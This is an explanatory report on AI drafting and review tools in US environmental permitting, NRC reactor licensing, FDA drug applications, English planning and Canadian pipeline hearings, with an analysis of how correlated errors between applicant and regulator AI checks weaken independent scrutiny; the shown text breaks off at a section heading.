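The bureau first works out how much review the line needs. Many routine actions fall under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency or Congress has found normally has no significant effect on the environment. If no exclusion fits, the agency generally writes an environmental assessment when it expects no significant effects or doesn't know how significant they would be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. If it expects significant effects, it writes a much longer environmental impact statement.

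*DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) describes the standard parts of an impact statement. For the power line, the bureau would explain why the battery needs it and compare it with other routes and with not building it. It would then describe the desert along each route and predict how construction would affect animals, water and nearby residents. Agency staff or their contractors have usually written these documents, but a growing number of agencies accept drafts from the developer.

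Members of the public comment, the agency responds and revises its study, and an official decides whether to allow the line. NEPA requires the agency to study the effects but not to choose the least harmful option, so the official can approve a line that will destroy habitat.

This limits what the review can do about a bad design from an AI that only does design. The review may reveal that the line would cut through a tortoise colony, but nobody involved will check the battery's gas sensors.

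| Stage | What the agency does | Where AI comes in | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of review | Looks for an exclusion that fits, or chooses between an assessment and an impact statement | PermitAI suggests exclusions that may apply | Recommends and a person decides |
| Research | Finds earlier reviews and data about the area | SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA find and summarise documents | Drafts |
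| Writing | Describes the area, the alternatives and the effects | WriteNEPA fills in a template from approved sources | Drafts |
| Public comments | Sorts the comments and answers them | CommentNEPA sorts and summarises them | Drafts; staff write the answers |
| Decision | Approves, rejects or sets conditions | None | An official decides |

### PermitAI

Most of the tools in the table belong to PermitAI, a project that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began in 2023 for the US Department of Energy. It is built on a collection of more than 140,000 documents from about 60,000 past projects. Agencies had kept these files separately, so an official planning a power line could easily miss a study that another agency had done of the same valley.

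The official can now search the collection or ask a chatbot questions, such as what earlier reviews concluded about desert tortoises in San Bernardino County. *PermitAI*, a set of slides about the project from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that testers did this kind of research about 50% more efficiently.

CommentNEPA divides each letter into separate points, summarises them and sorts them into categories such as noise or water. According to the laboratory's slides, it processes more than 2,500 comments an hour and cut the time needed by an average of 94% in more than ten real cases from four agencies.

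It also reports that the program classified comments "generally similarly" to experts, but that phrase does not specify the error rate. If a project drew 10,000 comments and the program put 2% in the wrong category, 200 comments would go to the wrong specialist. Tired staff also misfile comments, so it would be useful to compare the program's error rate with theirs.

Staff at several agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency, are testing parts of PermitAI or preparing to. The laboratory's project web page, *PermitAI*, describes the tools as supporting experts' decisions without replacing them. The efficiency figures come from the team that built the tools. They measure speed, so they are weaker evidence of whether the reviews are better or worse.

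The PermitAI team also wants to help companies prepare their submissions, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). A developer's AI could then draft the review, and the agency's AI could help check it. If both relied on the same old documents, the agency's AI would have trouble noticing what the developer's AI had missed.

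### How well agents draft

The best evidence on drafting comes from DraftNEPABench, a test that the laboratory built with OpenAI. Nineteen biologists, engineers, lawyers and other specialists who had written impact statements prepared 102 tasks. Each task was to write one section of a real statement, such as the part on noise or waste. The statements came from 18 federal agencies and one Hawaiian state agency, and the sections averaged 1,266 words.

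The specialists gave the AI a good deal of help, providing detailed instructions and the sources to use for every task, six on average. For example, the agent had to write five paragraphs for a section on land use at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Under the instructions, the second paragraph had to describe the scenery and what the public can see of the site, including its lights at night.

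Acharya and colleagues tested three coding agents, which are built to write software but can work with any files. They also tested the underlying language models without the agent software, giving them relevant passages from the sources. Each system wrote five drafts per task. Three AI models then graded every draft from 1 (seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete), using criteria the specialists had written.

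The specialists themselves graded a sample of 25 tasks. For each task, they saw only one draft per agent, the one the AI judges had scored highest.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall, from AI judges | Overall, from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5 without an agent | 1.90 | 4.11 | 2.41 | Not graded |

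All four systems wrote more clearly than they wrote accurately. This is a problem for reviewers, who are less likely to check a fluent paragraph than a muddled one. GPT-5 without an agent wrote almost as clearly as Codex CLI, an agent that also ran on GPT-5, but much less accurately. The agents could go back to the sources, look up more facts and revise their drafts.

The specialists judged several of Claude Code's drafts as good as the published text or better, but said some of Codex CLI's would take more work to fix than writing the section from scratch. Straightforward descriptions, such as those of local air quality, were more reliably usable than sections that combined data from many places or called for judgement.

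The specialists' grades probably overstate what an official would get from a single attempt, because the specialists saw only the best of five attempts. They also graded tasks they had written themselves, though a second group of specialists gave broadly similar scores. But all the agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them, so an agency that repeated the test today would probably see better drafts.

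OpenAI (2026) reports that the 19 specialists found the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. This is an estimate of potential savings from a company that sells one of the systems. If five hours is 15% of the drafting time, a person would take about 33 hours to draft the subsection.

Even saving the full 15% of drafting time would shorten a review only slightly. If the review of the power line takes 24 months and staff spend six of them drafting, the review would be about 27 days shorter, or less than 4%. OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed projects to eventually fall from months to weeks. To achieve that, agencies would have to shorten or drop many other steps, such as field surveys, consultation with tribes and other agencies, and public comment periods.

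The benchmark also left out the discretion involved in real permitting. Somebody had already decided what each section should cover and which sources were relevant. The agents didn't have to notice that a wildlife survey was missing, weigh a tribe's objection or decide whether an effect was serious enough to require another route. OpenAI warns that models may not point out incomplete or contradictory sources unless told to. Acharya and colleagues say their criteria don't fully measure whether a draft would stand up in court.

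### Choosing how much review to do

Software that finds a categorical exclusion can save far more time than software that drafts documents, because the agency no longer has to write an assessment or an impact statement. A mistake also matters more. If an official wrongly accepts a suggested exclusion for the power line, the agency won't write the chapter that would have covered the tortoises.

In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, launched a pilot of CE Works, a platform that helps agencies determine whether a project qualifies for an exclusion. The council built it with the technology arm of the General Services Administration and is testing it with the Bureau of Land Management's office in Moab, Utah, according to Construction Dive. Such a platform can work through a fixed list of questions without much AI. CE Works helps with the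 determination, so it is at the second level of delegation at most.

The Permitting Council, a federal agency that coordinates approvals for large projects, is spending $14 million on AI tools at three other agencies. Its executive director, Emily Domenech, described the tools in Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). About half the money goes to the Army Corps of Engineers for a system that connects the steps of a review and automates routine tasks. The Corps expects the system to save more than 42,000 hours a year, equivalent to the work of 21 full-time employees.

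The Coast Guard, which issues permits for bridges over navigable water, will replace a system in which people copy details from one form to another by hand and sometimes make errors. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which helps expand broadband, will use AI to help decide whether a project needs an assessment or an impact statement. It will also automate the writing of passages that are the same in every assessment. NTIA expects to shorten its assessments by 3 to 60 days.

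The council deliberately chose tools that don't use AI's full reasoning abilities. Domenech said some of the work is as simple as replacing a PDF with an online form, which the government could have done a decade ago. She isn't worried that opponents will sue because an AI made the decision, since staff will still review every application.

Ordinary software may therefore account for much of the time that agencies expect to save. An official who no longer has to copy addresses between spreadsheets can still refuse a permit. NTIA's tool is a partial exception because it suggests a level of review, which will influence how much anyone studies the project.

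### The permitting act of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (Geman, *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, 2026). The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) had called the bill potentially the most ambitious attempt in modern American history to speed up infrastructure permits.

According to *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026), an agency now has one year to approve or reject a complete application that needs neither an assessment nor an impact statement. If it misses the deadline, the developer can ask a court to order a decision and, in some circumstances, to award damages.

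An October version of the bill also put pressure on officials personally. Senior staff responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half of each working week fixing the delay. The agency's head could travel no more than 25 miles on official business until the agency finished the review. The lawyer David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, quotes these clauses in a memo (Bookbinder 2026, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*).

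The act also makes it easier to avoid a detailed review. It excludes more activities from such review, including certain geothermal tests, work on gas pipelines and small repairs costing less than $10 million. Under the bill as introduced, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarises, an equivalent state or tribal review can replace the federal one, and the lead agency's choice of review binds the other agencies involved. An agency can also combine two or more exclusions for one project, but not overlapping ones that depend on size or cost limits.

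Software is well suited to combining exclusions. An agency with 100 exclusions has 4,950 possible pairs. No official would try them all for one power line, but a program could check them in seconds and propose whichever pair avoids the most work.

Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the largest changes, which concern lawsuits. Opponents used to have up to six years to challenge a review and now have 150 days. They can sue only over an issue they raised themselves during the public comment period, and they must allege direct harm. If they win, the court can send the review back for correction but can't cancel the permit, so construction can continue.

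Joule Post cites research by Resources for the Future to show why developers wanted this. Nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed an impact statement were challenged in court. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. Opponents may prefer to challenge the more difficult projects, so the lawsuits may not account for the whole 15-month difference.

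Bookbinder argues that agencies will now put as little effort as possible into their reviews, because even a terrible review can't stop a project. He acknowledges that the change is smaller than it looks. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits, especially after the Supreme Court told them in 2025 to defer to agencies on what a review should cover.

His argument applies especially to AI drafts. Under the old law, a developer could have lost its permit over an invented study of tortoises, so both the developer and the agency had reason to check the references. Now the agency would correct the review while construction continued. The project's opponents also gain less from finding such a mistake, so they have less reason to look for one than a losing bidder has in public purchasing.

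The act also stops agencies, with some exceptions, from revoking or substantially changing the permits of fully approved projects. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, welcomes other parts of the act, including its reforms to the electricity grid, but objects in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that this provision freezes the government's analysis at the moment of approval. If approvals become harder to reverse, it matters more whether the official examined the draft before approving it.

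The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text that the sponsors prepared, promotes software in general more than AI. None of its section headings refers to AI, but its definition of the technology that agencies should use for NEPA covers digital tools, applications and "other technological capabilities", which is broad enough to include AI.

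Johansson (2026) explains in *BAAJA implementation* that by 1 June 2027, 180 days after the signing, agencies must have tools that can screen projects automatically, analyse maps and help with public comments. An agency could meet these requirements with PermitAI or much simpler programs. Johansson suggests judging the tools by whether staff can trace a screening result back to the information behind it.

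The deadlines give agencies a strong reason to use AI, although this isn't competitive pressure. Agencies could also meet them by hiring more people, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must fund enough agency staff if it wants permitting done well. An agency that gets the deadlines without the staff will find it hard to turn down a tool that drafts a section in ten minutes, or to spend long checking the draft.

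### Copied errors and public comments

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, objects that PermitAI could repeat old mistakes faster. Past reviews may contain outdated assumptions, weak protections or poor treatment of tribes' concerns. At a webinar, the PermitAI team acknowledged that the system doesn't track whether a court found a review inadequate or whether the review's information is out of date.

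Suppose a 2009 review found no tortoises in a valley because the surveyors came in the wrong season. An official who asks an AI tool about the valley today may get a confident summary of that finding. If the next review repeats it, a later official will find two documents that agree, both based on the same survey.

People copied from old reviews long before PermitAI existed, and they had no easy way to find later studies that contradicted the ones they were using, which a good search tool should help with. PermitAI is also designed to attach sources to its drafts and to check citations of regulations against the current rules. Neither feature would expose the bad survey, since the citation to it would be accurate. The laboratory could fix part of the problem by recording in its database which reviews courts have rejected, but most errors never reach a court.

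The group also fears that software will reduce public comments to data. Comments are one of the few ways residents and tribes can speak directly to the officials deciding about their land. A summary might record that 300 people mentioned "subsistence" but omit the one letter explaining which river crossing the caribou use.

The laboratory responds that sorting lets experts start on the substance as soon as comments arrive. That helps if nobody would otherwise finish reading the letters, and it helps more if people start using AI to write objections. But it depends on the experts reading the letters as well as the summary. The group itself welcomes parts of PermitAI, and thinks the document search could help the public understand past decisions and a tool for finding open consultations could bring more people into them. But federal staff are still the main testers, and most of the tools meant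 for the public aren't available yet.

Sorting comments correctly matters more under the new act, because people can now sue only over issues they raised themselves. If a program files a resident's point about groundwater under "general opposition", the agency may never answer it. The original letter would still prove that the resident had raised it, if the agency kept the letter as well as the summary.

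Shorter reviews could affect public participation more than software does. Bookbinder says long reviews gave environmental groups time to organise and inform the public. He is less troubled by the 150-day limit on lawsuits, since anyone who followed the review can decide within that time whether to sue.

### England's planning assistant

In England, councils decide most planning applications, and about 70% of these come from householders who want, for example, an extension or a loft conversion. The UK government is testing Augmented Planning Decisions, an AI tool for these applications. It announced the trial in June 2026 in the press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty are building it under an £8.2 million contract.

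During the tender, the ministry asked bidders to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts assessed. This gave the people who would use the software some influence over which company won, before the government committed to a design.

*Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, describes how the tool handles an application. The tool first collects the site details on one screen and points out missing information. It then finds the relevant national and local policies, makes a first judgement on whether the proposal complies, and cites the exact passages. Next it summarises neighbours' letters and picks out their main objections. Finally it drafts the officer's report, with reasons and any conditions.

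For an extension four metres from a neighbour's kitchen window, the tool might find and quote the council's daylight policy and conclude that the extension complies. The officer can follow the citation, disagree and rewrite the reasoning. Google DeepMind says that officers review every line and keep the power to approve or reject, and that the tool records each step. This arrangement is the second level of delegation.

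Trials began in May 2026 with three councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset. The government hopes to cut the time for a typical householder application from eight weeks to four. MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team, said in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) that it would decide at the end of the summer whether to add nine more councils for a year. Any national rollout would come in 2027 or later and depend on the results.

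Faster assessment won't shorten the wait by the same proportion. Councils must normally give neighbours 21 days to comment, which takes up three of the four weeks in the government's target. An officer may also want to visit a neighbour's home before deciding. The tool can't shorten the comment period or the visit, but it could clear the backlog of applications waiting for an officer to open them.

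The ministry's long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions", but it also promises that a human planning officer will always be involved. It would be hard to do both if the officer had to read every line. Officers could read each draft quickly or check a sample of decisions afterwards, but with sampling, the tool would be making decisions itself, within limits.

Having an officer read each AI draft on a householder application is a real check, and cost is a poor reason for the government to give it up. England receives around 350,000 planning applications a year, about 245,000 of them from householders. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each draft, reading them all would take about 82,000 hours, or the working year of roughly 50 people. Spread over some 300 councils, that is about one full-time officer for every six councils.

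A second tool, Extract, raises fewer questions about who decides. It turns old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into searchable data. It has been available to every English council since June, and the government expects it to save the average council around 255 hours a year. Officers still need to check the results, because a misread boundary on a conservation map could affect every later application on a street.

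### Permits that software issues

Before an authority can remove the official from a decision, it needs rules that software can check, as in rooftop solar permitting. SolarAPP+, which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed, is a website where an installer enters the details of a planned system, such as the panels, wiring and roof type. The software checks them against the building, electrical and fire codes and issues the permit at once if everything complies. Otherwise, the installer has to correct the design or apply to the local building department in the usual way.

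This is the third level of delegation, although SolarAPP+ follows fixed rules and uses little that people would now call AI. A 2022 California law requires most cities and larger counties to offer such automatic permits for home solar systems.

In the laboratory's own evaluations, projects with automatic permits typically reached final inspection a couple of weeks sooner than others and didn't fail it more often. Installers choose which projects to submit this way and may pick simpler ones, so the comparison could overstate the software's benefits. The finding is still encouraging because inspectors check the finished system regardless of how the installer got the permit.

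Rooftop solar permits are easy to automate because the systems are small and similar, the codes spell out most of what matters, and an inspector visits the house before the owner switches the system on. The inspector can catch a loose connection or a panel that doesn't match the application. A fault that breaks no written rule could get past the software, but it would usually endanger only one house.

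City building departments have also begun to use AI to check plans for whole houses. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California arranged for the city and county to use Archistar's program, which compares plans with zoning and building codes. The program finds problems that applicants can correct before they apply, and the building department still decides whether to issue the permit. Houses vary far more than solar panel installations, and their plans may be ambiguous, so it is harder to write rules that cover every case.

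Software is much further from being able to approve the grid battery alone, because the battery's fire plan depends on the site's layout, the nearest water supply and how quickly the local fire brigade can arrive. A town could still automate parts of the review, such as checking the distance between containers, and leave the fire officer to judge whether the crew could put out a fire.

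## AI in licence applications and regulatory filings

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provides the kind of outside check on reactors that design-only AI depends on. Unlike an environmental review, an NRC review covers the safety of the design itself, and the NRC can refuse a licence. Applicants and NRC staff have both begun to use AI for this work, and their tools draw on some of the same documents.

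### How a reactor application works

The largest part of an application is the safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and analyses possible accidents, such as a loss of coolant. Technical specifications set the limits operators must stay within. The applicant also files an environmental report, emergency and security plans, and evidence that it can pay for the project.

US law requires the applicant to make the statements in a licence application under oath or affirmation, so a company officer has to swear to them even if software wrote most of the application. The commissioners, or senior staff acting under their authority, issue the licence.

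Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe the steps in reviewing a power uprate, which lets an existing reactor produce more power. Staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. Specialists then examine it in detail, send the company questions, and draft a safety evaluation with gaps for the answers. The company files supplements, and the staff finish the evaluation. Reviews of new reactors follow a similar pattern on a larger scale.

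| Stage | AI on the applicant's side | AI on the NRC's side |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | Gordian drafts chapters; Microsoft offers a tool that looks for missing information (recommends) | None needed |
| Checking and technical review | None needed | SimplifAI finds and summarises documents for staff (drafts) |
| Questions and answers | Proposed agents would settle minor questions (acts within limits) | The same proposal covers the NRC's side |
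| Oath and licence | None; a company officer swears | None; the NRC issues the licence |

### A chapter in a day

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar, had produced 208 pages of a reactor application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks. The department ran the test with Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories.

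According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian had a preliminary safety analysis of the same gas-cooled reactor, which specialists had already written in the format the DOE uses for its own approvals. The tool also had the federal regulations, the NRC's public document database and two related safety documents. It retrieved relevant passages and wrote text that cited them. Experts had prepared instructions for each step, which covered what each section must contain and limited the tool to statements it could cite.

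Gordian therefore converted one agency's document into another's and did not have to analyse a reactor from scratch. Such conversion is tedious and worth automating. The expert who reviewed the result compared it to a "Revision 0", or first draft.

The tool also flagged information missing from its sources, which could save the applicant a round of questions later. But it had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700°C and 750°C and must never exceed 850°C. A draft that gave 850°C as the top of the normal range would look correct, and an operator who relied on it could run the reactor with no safety margin during normal operation.

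One expert's opinion of one chapter doesn't establish an error rate, and the department was still developing a way to score Gordian's output. Idaho National Laboratory also plans to evaluate the tools it is testing with Microsoft. Its specialists will ask the questions a regulator would and count the errors, according to *AI For Permitting*, Lacich's slides for an NRC workshop. The slides also include Microsoft's own estimate that its software could save 25% to 75% of the cost of compiling permit documents.

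*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Rear, Rizk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect some gain in quality as well as speed. It describes the traditional process as a collection of static documents poorly integrated across engineering disciplines. If the cooling engineers change a pump and nobody updates the electrical chapter, the application will contradict itself, and software can catch this more reliably than a tired editor.

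### What the NRC's staff use

The NRC launched its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of searching the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff can choose whether to use it. The NRC has since added versions for project managers and technical reviewers, each with selected documents and ready-made prompts. The agency's slides describe these versions as supporting professional judgement without replacing it. According to the NRC's list of its licensing improvements, the agency has also tried generative AI on an application for a uranium enrichment plant and uses Microsoft's Copilot to look for precedents.

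In June 2026 Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If so, the saving is much larger than any the environmental agencies have reported. But SimplifAI was then only ten months old, so any review that took longer than that had begun without it. In March, Sall had told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots.

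The NRC was also making many other changes. A 2025 executive order gave it no more than 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It has proposed narrower environmental reviews and a change to a radiation protection rule, and its chairman expects the overhaul to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Its independent panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, now concentrates on novel and noteworthy issues. Each of these changes could save months by itself. To isolate the effect of AI, the NRC would have to compare similar applications reviewed under the same rules with and without the software.

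Outsiders would find it hard to make that comparison. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* presents the agency's published inventory of AI uses as a contribution to transparency, but the inventory had just four entries in March. An applicant or a worried neighbour could not tell from it whether a reviewer had used AI on a particular file. The terminology has also become less helpful, because the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website under an executive order of September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) therefore uses the new term for the same tools.

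### The case against AI in nuclear licensing

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf make the most detailed case against these tools in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that the main purpose of licensing is to make the people responsible for a risk understand and control it, not to produce documents. Engineers who have to write the chapter on pump failures must work out what happens when a pump fails, and may discover that the plant needs another pump. They might not do so if they only corrected a finished draft.

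Guerra and Khlaaf also expect mistakes to get through review. A language model can misread a dose limit or leave something out and still write text that sounds compliant. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Checking carefully enough to overcome this could take longer than writing the document unaided, and Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

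Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weaker than this argument. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. Those models are long out of date, and they answered from memory, whereas Gordian had access to the source documents. Guerra and Khlaaf then compare the scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but a wrong quiz answer is a very different kind of event from a safety system failure.

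Two NASA researchers reviewed proposals to use language models for safety arguments, which are structured reasoning for why a system is acceptably safe. They found no studies that measured what the different methods cost or how automation affected the people supervising it. They warned that automation could set people up to fail by changing their role.

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. Khlaaf told 404 Media that AI-written safety analysis was especially worrying given a Department of Energy official's estimate that people would intervene in less than 5% of a future plant's normal operations.

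The department's answer is that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. This largely meets the objection about understanding in the Gordian test, because specialists had done the analysis before the tool was used. It is less convincing if AI also writes the kind of engineering and safety analysis reports that Gordian relied on, because the experts' main contribution will then be to read them. Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft have already shown AI generating such reports.

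The department also plans a "reviewing agent" that would compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance before anyone files them. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, published in the newsletter fissionstack, objects that the industry accounts strictly for its nuclear material but keeps no comparable account of the AI it uses. Drafting software could easily supply part of that account by attaching to each passage a record of the document and page it came from, as one experimental system for a small research reactor already does.

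### Agents between the two sides

A project at Argonne National Laboratory proposes letting AI agents handle much of the correspondence between applicant and regulator. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, describes an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications, which found that 95% of the exchanges raised no issue that would have blocked the project. The agents would settle such exchanges themselves, either through a quick informal route or a formal request for information.

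The slides compare a past application by the reactor company NuScale, which took seven years and cost $500 million, with a projected 15 months and $28 million, an 82% reduction in time. The conclusion gives a reduction of 65%, which implies a starting point of about 43 months, so the two percentages seem to use different baselines. Neither comes from a real licence review, and Dave acknowledges that adoption would need commitment from industry and government.

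The 95% figure also relies partly on hindsight, because reviewers often learn that a question was harmless only after reading the answer. Suppose a review involves 1,000 exchanges, of which 50 conceal a serious problem. If the agents wrongly classed one in ten of those 50 as minor, five serious problems would never reach a person. This is the third level of delegation, and its safety depends almost entirely on how well the agents recognise exceptions.

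Something similar could happen after a plant opens. US operators may make some changes without asking the NRC, provided a screening against set criteria shows that the changes don't need its approval. Developers are building agents for this screening, including one that challenges the others' analysis. If the agents and the engineer who signs the screening wrongly conclude that a change doesn't need approval, the NRC won't review it beforehand.

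### Trial reports and the FDA

A US application to sell a new medicine contains administrative forms, summaries, manufacturing details, and results from laboratory studies, animal studies and clinical trials. A company official signs a form certifying that the information is true and accurate, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug.

Companies have used AI drafting mainly for the clinical study report, which sets out one trial's methods, results and side effects. Merck, working with the consultancy McKinsey, reported in 2025 that AI had cut the work on a first draft from 180 hours to 80 and halved the number of errors. Anthropic says that Novo Nordisk, which uses its Claude models, cut its drafting time from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Merck's figure is more useful because it includes the time people spend reviewing the draft. All these companies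 have an interest in reporting impressive results.

A saving of 100 hours is two and a half weeks of one person's work. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, so faster drafting alone won't bring most medicines to patients much sooner.

The FDA introduced its own assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Staff can use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code, which puts it at the first level. During an earlier pilot, an FDA official said that AI did in minutes what used to take three days. In July 2025, CNN reported that employees had caught Elsa citing studies that didn't exist and misrepresenting real ones. The agency replied that using Elsa was voluntary, and in December it offered staff agents for longer tasks, including parts of the review of new products. Staff can catch a made-up study fairly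 easily because a search for it finds nothing, but a wrong dose attributed to a real study is much harder to spot.

Companies applying to sell a medicine send the FDA data on individual patients, and its statisticians can repeat the main calculations as a safeguard against errors in the application. If a draft says that a drug prevented 20% of heart attacks and the data show 12%, the recalculation will reveal the error, whichever model wrote it. This safeguard works less well for judgements. To decide whether a drug caused one patient's liver failure, somebody has to read the medical history, and two AI summaries of that history could leave out the same clue.

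### Pipeline hearings in Canada

Ultimarii, a company in Calgary, Canada, sells AI to help major projects through the permit backlog. In an interview with Hogg (2026), *How a Calgary AI company is helping major projects*, its president and co-founder, Josh Malate, talks about building AI that experts trust. That aim implies that the software drafts or recommends, and that experts will read and use its output.

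A company that wants to build a long pipeline between provinces applies to the Canada Energy Regulator. The regulator's commissioners hold a hearing and make a recommendation, and the federal cabinet decides. Before the hearing, the commissioners send the company written questions, and landowners, Indigenous nations and others who have joined the case can do the same. The record of past hearings is public, so an applicant's AI can study the questions asked in them and prepare answers. The regulator also publishes a searchable collection of tables and maps from earlier pipeline assessments, which applicants and the people questioning them can both use.

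People who join the case bring knowledge that neither side's software has. A trapper, for example, may know that a creek floods every May without having read it in the record. The trapper also has a reason to look for faults, having as much to lose from a badly placed crossing as anyone at the hearing.

### When both sides miss the same error

Two-sided automation doesn't automatically remove independent scrutiny. Two checkers are useful to the extent that they make different mistakes, and this can be put into numbers. Let a be the chance that the applicant's check misses an error, r the chance that the regulator's check misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always miss the same errors, if a and r are equal). Then:

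chance that both miss it = a × r + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × r(1 − r))

Suppose a draft contains 200 errors and each side misses 10% of them.

| Correlation between the two checks | Chance that both miss an error | Errors left in the approved file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

If both checkers miss exactly the same errors (a correlation of 1), the second check adds nothing. Better software helps, but a higher correlation can cancel the benefit. Two human checkers who each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.1, would let through about four of the 200 errors. So would two AI checkers that each miss only 4%, with a correlation of 0.5.

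One source of correlation is a shared model. A model that tends to confuse safety limits with operating ranges may make that mistake when drafting for the applicant and miss it when reviewing for the regulator. This could already happen in nuclear licensing, since SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model and Microsoft used one to demonstrate its licensing software, as Guerra and Khlaaf note. In medicines, Elsa reportedly ran on Claude when it launched, and Novo Nordisk uses Claude for drafting.

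Buying models from different companies would reduce shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. The study used multiple-choice questions and a CV-screening task, so its results don't give the value of ρ for a safety report.

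Shared documents can cause the same problem even if the models are different. Gordian had access to the NRC's public database, and SimplifAI answers from NRC documents. Atomic Canyon, another supplier, built its model on more than 50 million pages from the NRC, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Atomic Canyon's assistant is now available across the North American nuclear fleet, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One error in it could therefore appear in filings from many plants.

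Some of this sharing is harmless, because both sides should work from the same regulations, and a citation to the current rule is good evidence of what it requires. But the NRC's database also holds decades of claims by earlier applicants. A mistaken claim could mislead the AI on both sides, much as the bad tortoise survey could mislead later environmental reviews.

If the NRC adopts a reviewing agent like the one the Department of Energy is planning, and applicants can run it before they file, they will revise each draft until it passes. That will remove many real mistakes, but the NRC will then learn almost nothing from running the agent again, because the only errors left will be ones it can't detect.

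Nobody appears to have published a test in which AI drafted a real application, AI helped to review it, and researchers counted the errors that remained. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Engineers could plant 200 known errors in an old application, including a few wrong figures in the source documents, and compare which errors pairs of people, pairs of AI systems and mixed pairs missed.

The NRC can protect its independence by gathering evidence from outside the file. Its staff can model accidents with their own computer codes, and its inspectors can measure pipes themselves. Both require people who know reactors well enough to suspect that a figure is wrong. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could erode the skills of regulatory staff as well as operators. A reviewer who has spent ten years reading AI summaries may no longer know which accidents to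 model, even if they can still run the code.

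## AI in deployment: installing, releasing and running what has been approved

Once the grid battery has its permits, deployment begins. It includes scheduling the crews, connecting the equipment, releasing its control software, starting service and responding to faults. Agents already do much of the software work, but very little of the physical work.

| Setting | What the AI does | What people still do | Level of delegation |
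|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing software | Writes and tests a change; at some firms, releases it too | Set the agent's permissions, review some changes, decide what to do about faults | From recommending to acting within limits |
| Connecting plants to the grid | Checks applications; calculates overloads and the cost of upgrades | Validate the results, sign the agreement, build | Recommends and a person decides |
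| Small shops run by agents | Orders stock, sets prices, files for permits, hires staff | Serve customers, employ the staff legally, put up the money | Mostly acts within set limits |

### From a request to live service

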